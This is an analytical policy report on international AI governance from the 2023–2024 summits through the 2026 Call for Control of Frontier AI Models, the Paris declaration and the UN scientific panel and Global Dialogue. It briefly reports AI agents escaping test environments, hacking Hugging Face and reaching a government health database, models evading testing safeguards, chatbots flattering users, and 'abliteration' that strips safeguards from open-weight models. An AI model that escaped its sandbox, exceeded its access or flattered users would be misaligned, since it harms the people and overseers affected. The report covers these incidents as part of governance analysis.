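The invitation lists explain much of the agreement at the first two summits. Britain and South Korea chose about thirty governments, and nearly all of them signed. The smaller testing group was deliberately limited to like-minded governments. An anonymous policymaker quoted in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* said the G7's code of conduct took the same approach, starting with like-minded allies and working outward. A government statement to the UK Parliament pointed out that the 28 signatories from Britain's wider list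 represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That is a strong defense of the list when the measure is developer testing, but not when it is defense against misuse, which needs every state.

After 2024, invitations explain much less about which countries took part. The New Delhi venue was open to anyone, and governments could endorse the text without being there on the day, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did. More than half of the UN's members still have not endorsed it.

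The complaint about the agenda has better support. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, an assessment by the research institute Research ICT Africa, objects that global safety discussions concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections. When India put development at the center of the agenda, dozens of developing countries signed for the first time.

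But the host's diplomacy could explain much of this. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all joined the series when India, their largest neighbor, held the summit, just as the remaining EU members joined when France did. The agenda explanation also doesn't fit Nigeria well. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, including the Seoul text about biological weapons and models that evade oversight, but it isn't on the New Delhi list. South Africa signed in Paris and is also missing from the list. If African governments had stayed away because the agenda was remote from their concerns, these two should have been among the most likely to sign in New Delhi.

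Cost probably has little effect on who signs. The Seoul leaders' session was online and cost almost nothing to attend, yet it had only the same eleven participants as the testing session at Bletchley. Small states such as Bhutan, Gambia and Seychelles endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Expert staff matter more when governments are negotiating the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to EU governments on 10 February, differs from the version India published eleven days later only in grammar corrections and the list of names. A government that wanted different wording therefore had to ask for it before the delegates arrived.

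EU members are well placed to review drafts. According to the Council of the EU (2025), their delegations discussed drafts before the Paris summit and sent written comments in January, and the text they received on 4 February reflected that feedback. A small EU state can rely on 26 other governments to notice a bad paragraph. A ministry in Gambia has no equivalent unless a regional body reviews drafts for it. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, made a similar point to Devex, saying that "the people with the time and the resources" had dominated earlier standard-setting. The Paris timetable suggests that paying for flights solves the smaller part of the problem, though figures for each delegation's size and budget would be better evidence.

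Consensus drafting explains the content of the texts better than the length of the signatory lists. The New Delhi signatories include rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. They could all endorse the declaration because the drafters had left out anything that one of them might reject. For AI safety, this was a different failure from Bletchley's. The summit finally reached governments outside the AI policy community, but the drafters asked almost nothing of them.

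The effect of competing forums is harder to isolate. By late 2023, the participants at Bletchley could already cite parallel work in the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the African Union, and an initiative from China. The Paris signatories looked ahead to a UN dialogue and a summit in Kigali. The Africa Declaration from Kigali has about four times as many African endorsers as the text India offered ten months later. That doesn't prove that Kigali took attention away from New Delhi, because many of the same governments had also stayed out of Bletchley and Seoul before the Kigali summit.

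Invitation lists account for most of the pattern up to 2024. Since then, the host's region seems to have mattered at least as much as the agenda, and cost has mainly limited who can influence the text.

### Did the lists grow because the safety content shrank?

The pattern looks discouraging for anyone who wants both broad participation and strong commitments. The safety language became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, but the number of signatories fell by one, and China was among the countries that did not sign again. The language then weakened in Paris, where the number of signatories doubled, and almost disappeared in New Delhi, where the number grew by another half.

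The same retreat happened in groups that weren't growing, such as the G7. Its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covers testing for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves, but Kraus points out that its 2025 statement on AI never uses the word "safety". Kraus finds a similar change at NATO and the Munich Security Conference, and attributes it to the Trump administration, competition with China, pressure from industry and AI's growing commercial success. These causes are unrelated to the inclusion of more countries, such as Nepal.

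France began to give safety less priority before Donald Trump won the 2024 election and before anyone knew who would sign in Paris, so the change of government in Washington cannot fully explain the shift. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French developer Mistral AI. By May 2024 French officials were telling CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit.

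China didn't sign in Seoul, and the United States and Britain didn't sign in Paris. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda accepted the Seoul statement, the strongest of the four summit statements. Nothing in this record suggests that developing countries demanded weaker safety language as a condition of joining.

It is less clear whether seeking wider endorsement weakened the safety language at New Delhi. To win both American and Chinese endorsements, India had to avoid whatever either government opposed, and Kratsios had complained that a focus on safety holds back competition. If India cut safety language for this reason, seeking wider endorsement did weaken the text, but the cuts were made to add the United States, not thirty-odd developing countries. Comparing successive drafts would show who asked for which cuts, but the draft of 10 February can't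 settle the question because it was already a revised version.

So for Paris the evidence suggests coincidence, or at least causes that would have weakened the text however many countries signed it. No host has offered a text as specific as the Seoul statement to more than about thirty governments, so it isn't known how many of the other 160 would accept one.

### Presence and influence in New Delhi

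The most detailed criticism of the summit from inside India is *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Hickok, Mohan and their colleagues work at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an international human rights group, and they ran one of the larger side events. They acknowledge that India did more than earlier hosts by setting up working groups beforehand, accrediting events by outside organizations and putting civil society sessions on the main program. But the organizers did not let civil society attend on the day when the prime minister, other heads of state and senior executives appeared.

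Hickok and colleagues call the result a "participation paradox", in which organizers increasingly ask civil society groups to speak on panels but still give them little say over the agenda or the decisions. The dates of the EU draft support this complaint. The wording was essentially fixed by 10 February, so the sessions held the following week could not have changed the declaration, though the earlier working groups may have had some influence on it. Government delegates who came hoping to negotiate were also largely too late.

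The paper also blames the way the summits work. They have no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts, and no system for checking whether governments kept their promises. The Seoul thresholds are probably the best example. Twenty-seven governments and the EU had set themselves a task with a deadline, but when France took over as host, no permanent body was responsible for asking for the result.

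Alanoca and Okolo are harsher about the week itself. The dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. On the summit's only all-women panel, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, raised the scheduling conflict and the exclusion of civil society. The organizers had put that panel in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

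Research ICT Africa credits India with wider support but calls the governance commitments minimal. It regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers, the states less influential than the US and China. It also wants accountability for AI systems from design to monitoring after release. This is a request for more safety work on a different set of harms, and the New Delhi declaration met it no better than the Bletchley declaration had.

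India's case for the summit rests mainly on scale. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports 88 signatories, more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 students who pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly. The record is hardly evidence of anything. The investment is real enough, but much of it comes from Indian companies building in India, so it shows little about what Mozambique's government gained by signing.

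There are better arguments in the organizers' favor. Even Nelson welcomed the decision to drop the invitation-only rule. Adams told Devex that a summit in a developing country could help prevent a handful of countries from setting the rules for everyone, and saw New Delhi's approach as distinct from both American enthusiasm and European regulation. India also obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Testing in more languages is a safety measure with obvious value to a clinic whose patients don't speak English. But it is narrower than the promise 16 companies made in Seoul to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models.

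### Safety moves to the side events

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Nolan that participants in New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the declaration.

Alanoca and Okolo name four events outside the main program that have become more formal meeting places for people working on AI ethics and safety: AI Safety Connect, the Global South AI Research Colloquium, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium and the Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance. Hickok and colleagues helped run the last of these, which included more than 400 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society. A Global South network for sharing safety tests also began in New Delhi.

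A side event is a good place to work out a testing method or find a research partner, and its organizers can choose speakers the host government might leave off the main stage. But ministers don't endorse anything there. Moving discussions to side events also separates participants. Several delegates told Devex that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels, which gave technology companies, aid organizations and civil society fewer chances to meet one another. Newcomers from small ministries also find it much harder to get into those dinners than into the main sessions.

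### The summits announced for 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host in 2027 and hold its own summit in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues noted in March 2026 that nobody had confirmed either plan. They worry that fewer researchers and civil society groups from developing countries will attend once the summit returns to Europe, and that the agenda will move away from their concerns.

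Alanoca and Okolo cite visas and hotel bills in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, as obstacles to attending, and ask for financial support for those who need it. They also want civil society to help design the agenda, which may be more useful. If Switzerland follows the timetable of Paris and New Delhi, governments will have settled the wording before most delegates arrive in June, so travel grants alone would not help those delegates change it.

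## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris declaration of 2026

On 21 September 2026, nine months before the Geneva summit, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for tighter control of the most capable AI models. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed it at its launch. Seven weeks later, six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies signed a longer declaration in Paris. Both texts return to the safety questions that the New Delhi declaration had left out. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of either text.

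### What the Call asks for

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has fewer than 250 words before the signatures. It points to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and it makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
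- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

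The Call uses the word "mandatory" only in its request to companies. A company can require its own staff to test a model, but only a government can make testing a legal duty, and the Call doesn't ask any government to pass such a law. The third request is also mild, since it asks states only to explore an institution. The Call doesn't say what the thresholds are or who should set them. The governments that signed the Seoul statement took on the task of setting thresholds in 2024 and missed their own deadline.

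The leaders also promise that tighter oversight will not leave some countries further behind in access to AI's benefits. This promise is needed because each of the three requests could widen the gap. A large American company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a start-up in Nairobi, and a developer that has to satisfy many regulators may skip small markets. The Call's only remedy is the promise of expertise and evaluation for every region. It doesn't say who would pay for them, and it doesn't mention computing power or the price of using a model.

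### Who signed the Call

Støre recruited at least some of the signatories by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026). The article describes the effort as the work of "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers", but the signatories are a somewhat broader group.

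| UN regional group | Member states | The Call, at launch | The Paris declaration, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 11: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye | 6: Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3: Estonia, Latvia, Moldova | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 4: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 2: Bahrain, Japan |
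| Africa | 54 | 2: Kenya, South Africa | 1: Sierra Leone |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 20 countries are non-Western by most definitions: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American, South Asian or low-income country signed at launch. Ten of the 20 had already signed the Bletchley Declaration. Six of the other ten are Nordic or Baltic states, including Norway itself, so the Call brought in few governments from far outside the AI policy community.

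Reports differ on the number of countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the press release for the launch, gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The higher figure is probably a mistake, because the list has 21 names besides the Commission's president, and two of them are Finnish.

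The Call remains open, and roughly ten more countries signed it in the six weeks to 2 November. That brought the total to about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a Slovak news agency report.

Stanciuc pointed out that the most important absentees at launch were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence. But Britain, France and Japan each had their own project. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027. France was preparing a Security Council meeting on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, offered to host an AI summit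 and promoted the Hiroshima Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that Japan had launched with other governments.

All three countries later signed the Paris declaration, which cites the Call approvingly. Rivalry over who leads the process therefore explains their absence better than opposition to safety rules does, although they may also have disliked the idea of a new international institution. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their AI initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement does not amount to a British endorsement of the Call.

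### What the Paris declaration commits its signatories to

France hosted the signing on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society bodies are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

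Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list of endorsers leaves out Sakana AI and all four civil society bodies without explanation. The declaration is still open to new endorsements.

It is more than three times as long as the Call and covers most subjects, though not all, in more detail.

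| Subject | The Call | The Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release | A common evaluation framework; compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access to assess the risks | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Rapid alerts, a common way to classify incidents, timely sharing of serious ones |
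| Shutdown | – | Developers install mechanisms to stop models they control, even during training |
| Liability | – | Laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | – | Governments offer confidential channels |
| Access for other countries | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Existing networks can make test methods and results more accessible |
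| International body | Explore a new institution | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help |

The Paris text is stronger on incidents and shutdowns. Its signatories also commit to publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to building a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments. A ministry without its own evaluators could use these. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, but agree that open-weight development has benefits worth preserving.

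The declaration is arguably weaker than the Call on testing. It never mentions testing before release, and its sentence on independent evaluators uses "appropriate" twice. The agreed wording also seems to have changed late. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification", as does the Dutch one. Verification means checking that others keep their promises, and the declaration has no procedure for it.

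*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The complaint is fair, since the text contains no deadlines or penalties and relies on "competent national authorities" to set standards and oversee developers. That reliance may mean very little for American companies at the federal level. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that leaves audits to their own boards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment provides for no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. State laws such as California's still apply.

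### Why fewer governments signed the longer text

The obvious explanation is that fewer governments will sign a more detailed text. A government that signs the Paris declaration accepts that its laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, and it promises to protect people who report dangers inside AI companies. A foreign minister would normally want to consult the justice ministry about both, which takes time.

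This explanation doesn't work well for Germany, Ireland and Spain, which signed the Call but are not on the Paris list of 10 November. EU law already requires developers of advanced models to report serious incidents, so signing the declaration would have committed these countries to fairly little that was new.

The two counts are also not quite comparable. Støre and Stubb collected signatures before they published the Call, while the Paris figure of nine dates from the day after the signing. The declaration reports on "today's discussions" among the leaders and chief executives at the event, and governments that weren't there had less occasion to sign.

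That same week, however, France got dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, to sign a separate declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The Emirates had also signed the Call in September, but they are not on the list of signatories to the declaration on frontier models. Either the content of that declaration deterred governments or France asked only a few of them to sign, and the invitation list would show which.

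Developing countries had a further reason to hesitate over the Paris declaration. The Call had promised expertise and evaluation for every region, but the declaration only mentioned what existing networks can do. Of the Call's seven non-Western signatories, only Bahrain signed the declaration. Sierra Leone, a low-income country, also signed it, so the weaker wording on access did not deter every developing country.

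The Call asks companies to test their models, but its 20 countries include none of the main countries where frontier developers are based. The Paris declaration has a shorter list of signatories, but it includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably matter more for developer testing than another dozen governments would. Google, Meta and every Chinese developer are missing from the list.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

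Støre and Stubb timed the Call for the week when national leaders give their annual speeches at the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

Two days after the Call, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting. It argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, for instance in biology and cyberattacks.

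Recent events supported that argument. In July, a group of OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (Both companies later signed the Paris declaration.) On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, repeated that position to the Council, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax" that week, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls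 needed for AI?* (2026). Its absence from the Call therefore seems to have more to do with who proposed it than with oversight itself, though that is an inference. The United States has a veto in the Council, which therefore cannot impose rules on AI developers against American wishes.

### Four kinds of objection and what could meet them

The other governments that spoke in New York objected on four main grounds: access, sovereignty, other priorities and distrust of regulation. Jahangir and Hendrix collected many of the statements. The speakers were stating national positions, not formally replying to the Call, so it takes some guesswork to say which changes to its text would win them over.

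Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, made the clearest argument about access. He told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control the technology. The Call contains no request to slow down, but mandatory testing and capability thresholds could have a similar effect if only a few governments decided which models pass. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed UN fund for capacity building.

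The Call recognizes this concern in its access clause, but the clause contains no commitment that Pakistan could hold other governments to. A firmer clause could limit restrictions to models above a published capability threshold and end any pause on a fixed date unless a body open to all UN members renews it. It could also ask developers to offer each model that passes its tests on equal terms in every participating country. Developers could host the models themselves to avoid handing over the weights. Companies would resist losing the freedom to choose their markets, and the clause would not change American limits on chip exports.

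Sovereignty covers two demands, freedom to decide at home and a voice in decisions that apply to everyone. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, made the first when he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the second when she asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, agreed with Mottley at the Security Council, where she objected to receiving standards that developing countries had not adequately helped to create.

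To satisfy India, the Call could leave testing to national authorities and ask other countries to recognize their results. The Paris declaration already takes a step toward this by referring to nationally recognized standards. But a lenient authority could then approve a dangerous model for every country that recognizes its results, so recognition would have to depend on shared minimum tests, and India might object to those too.

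Barbados needs a change in procedure more than a change in wording. Støre and Stubb opened a finished text for endorsement. They could instead publish a draft, invite written comments from all 193 UN members and give small ministries several months to reply.

South Africa still raised this objection after its president signed the Call. Three days after he signed, his foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Lamola linked that demand to the continent's critical minerals, and Suminwa similarly cited Congolese cobalt. Minerals give both countries bargaining power that most states without large data centers lack. Türkiye, another signatory, wants to go much further than the Call. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan urged governments to move faster toward a UN convention on AI.

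Nigeria's speech is better read as an objection to discussions that start with catastrophe, from a government with other priorities, than as hostility to safety rules. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," before listing what AI could do for health care, education and agriculture. But Tinubu was already president when Nigeria endorsed the Seoul statement on severe risks, and the country is drafting some fairly demanding duties for AI providers. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, was missing from the Call at launch and from the Paris list, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, also spoke mainly about sharing AI's benefits.

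A wider definition of an incident could help answer this objection. The Paris declaration concentrates on cyber incidents, loss of control and warning signs of serious harm, so a wrong dose at a clinic in Lagos might not count. If the common classification included failures in health care, schools and public services, Nigeria's ministries would get something useful from the system. But officials would have many more reports to sort through and could miss a grave one.

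Argentina is the hardest case because no rewording of the Paris declaration would both keep mandatory testing and win President Javier Milei's signature. Milei told the General Assembly that government control over AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate preemptively, and he offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. The offer conflicts with the declaration's language on responsibility for cross-border damage, and it could attract developers who want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

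Governments like Milei's might accept a separate agreement on incidents. His promise concerns rules made in advance, so a duty to warn other states after an AI system has caused serious harm would not clearly break it. Even the United States, which opposes global governance, has accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

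## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2026, when Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo demanded a part in writing AI rules, the UN already had two new bodies meant to offer them one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that began work in February 2026, reviews research on AI's capabilities, benefits and harms. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Every UN member has a seat in the Dialogue, but neither body can make binding rules.

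### How the UN set up the two bodies

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital policy, governments promised to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The same day, the United States cast the only vote against a separate resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

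| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and compare national practices |
| Output | A yearly report, with shorter briefs in between | A summary written by two co-chairs |
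| Duration | Terms run to 11 February 2029 | Sessions in 2026 and 2027 |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew up the list of panel members, and the Assembly voted on it as a whole. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that the selection covered 140 countries and that the members come from all five UN regions. The founding resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold no more than a tenth of the seats, although their countries produce most of the world's notable AI models. The rule makes the panel easier for other governments to trust but somewhat reduces its direct knowledge of frontier systems.

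In February the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 nominees. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Another 72 members did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies in Europe and Asia nonetheless voted in favor, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

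The two abstentions and the second "no" vote are weak evidence of hostility to the project. Ukraine, which abstained, supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions including a state-owned bank. Paraguay, which voted "no", later endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

The 117 supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to make capacity building a "core issue". Britain asked the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. Uruguay, speaking for the UN's main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, wanted those countries to have a fair role in shaping AI governance.

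### The panel's preliminary report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, chair the panel. They presented its preliminary report in Geneva five months after the members were appointed. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, and child safety. It documents links between chatbots' tendency to flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

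Its main finding on frontier safety is that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. Bengio said in an interview before the meeting that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

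Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence. That is a reasonable way to help 40 experts from rival countries keep working together. But a small ministry that accepts the findings must still decide for itself whether to pass a testing law, train evaluators or do nothing.

The panel also relies on existing research, and companies do much of the important research in private. A yearly cycle is also slow for this subject. At the growth rate in the panel's report, the tasks that agents can handle would become three to eight times as large before the next edition. The planned briefs could fill some of the gap, but the first ones will cover the environment, child safety and how well different kinds of rules work.

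### Who spoke in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, by the UN's count. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. All 193 UN members were invited and at least 30 did not attend, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table. Attendance was far higher than the 90 countries that have endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but attending a meeting commits a government to even less than endorsing the declaration does.

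The United States took part at working level despite its objections. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify that systems meet them. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centers run on renewable energy by 2030.

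Governments' written statements differ on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The analysis also found that the statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. The scholars thought access to the technology was the theme on which governments might make commitments.

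### How much of the Dialogue concerned frontier safety

The United Nations divided the program into four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The safety theme, a quarter of the thematic program, also covered interoperability, meaning ways for different countries' AI rules to work together.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the safety session. Bogantes cited the 2024 figure of 118 countries outside the main AI discussions, and made the session's most practical proposal. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she asked governments to agree on five things before the 2027 meeting:

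- shared terminology
- comparable risk categories
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that other countries can use
- ways to evaluate models in many languages

Mutual recognition of tests and audits would come later. This "minimal viable interoperability" would let each country keep its own laws and introduce the measures as its institutions became able to apply them.

Even this modest plan is harder than it sounds. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that works under many countries' rules, told the session that his company had tried and failed to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. He gave the example of transparency, which in one international standard means that people must be able to explain a model's behavior, but under the EU's AI Act means keeping evidence such as system logs. A company could meet one of these requirements without meeting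 the other. Governments that agreed to require transparency would still have to agree on what inspectors should check.

Little of this reached the main conclusions. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the whole Dialogue, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw governments and other participants converging:

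- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

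None of the four mentions frontier models, testing before release or incident reporting.

The consultations before Geneva drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This doesn't mean governments reject safety, because the ranking shows only their top priority. A ministry also needs AI specialists before it can apply a testing law.

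López and Tammsaar acknowledged that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of holding consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas", in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

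Two weeks after the summary appeared, Finlay and Bogantes went much further than its conclusions in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also ask the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the promises companies made in Seoul. Bogantes, a minister from Costa Rica, is thus arguing publicly for pre-deployment testing, although her country has no frontier developer. She and Finlay were stating their own position, which the other delegations had not adopted.

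### What civil society groups from developing countries asked for

Three days before the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil society groups, issued five demands. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they want governments to:

- end "AI extractivism", in which poorer countries supply cheap labor, minerals, land, water and energy for systems that others control
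- apply the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI
- hold companies accountable along the whole chain of production
- share the value of data more fairly between countries
- invest in publicly owned computing power around the world

This list does not include the word "safety", though holding companies accountable could certainly serve it. After the meeting, the Global South Alliance and four other coalitions made more specific requests in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the co-chairs to make precaution the baseline for developing and using AI. They also proposed bans or moratoria on certain systems, including those used for biometric mass surveillance and those that meaningfully add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

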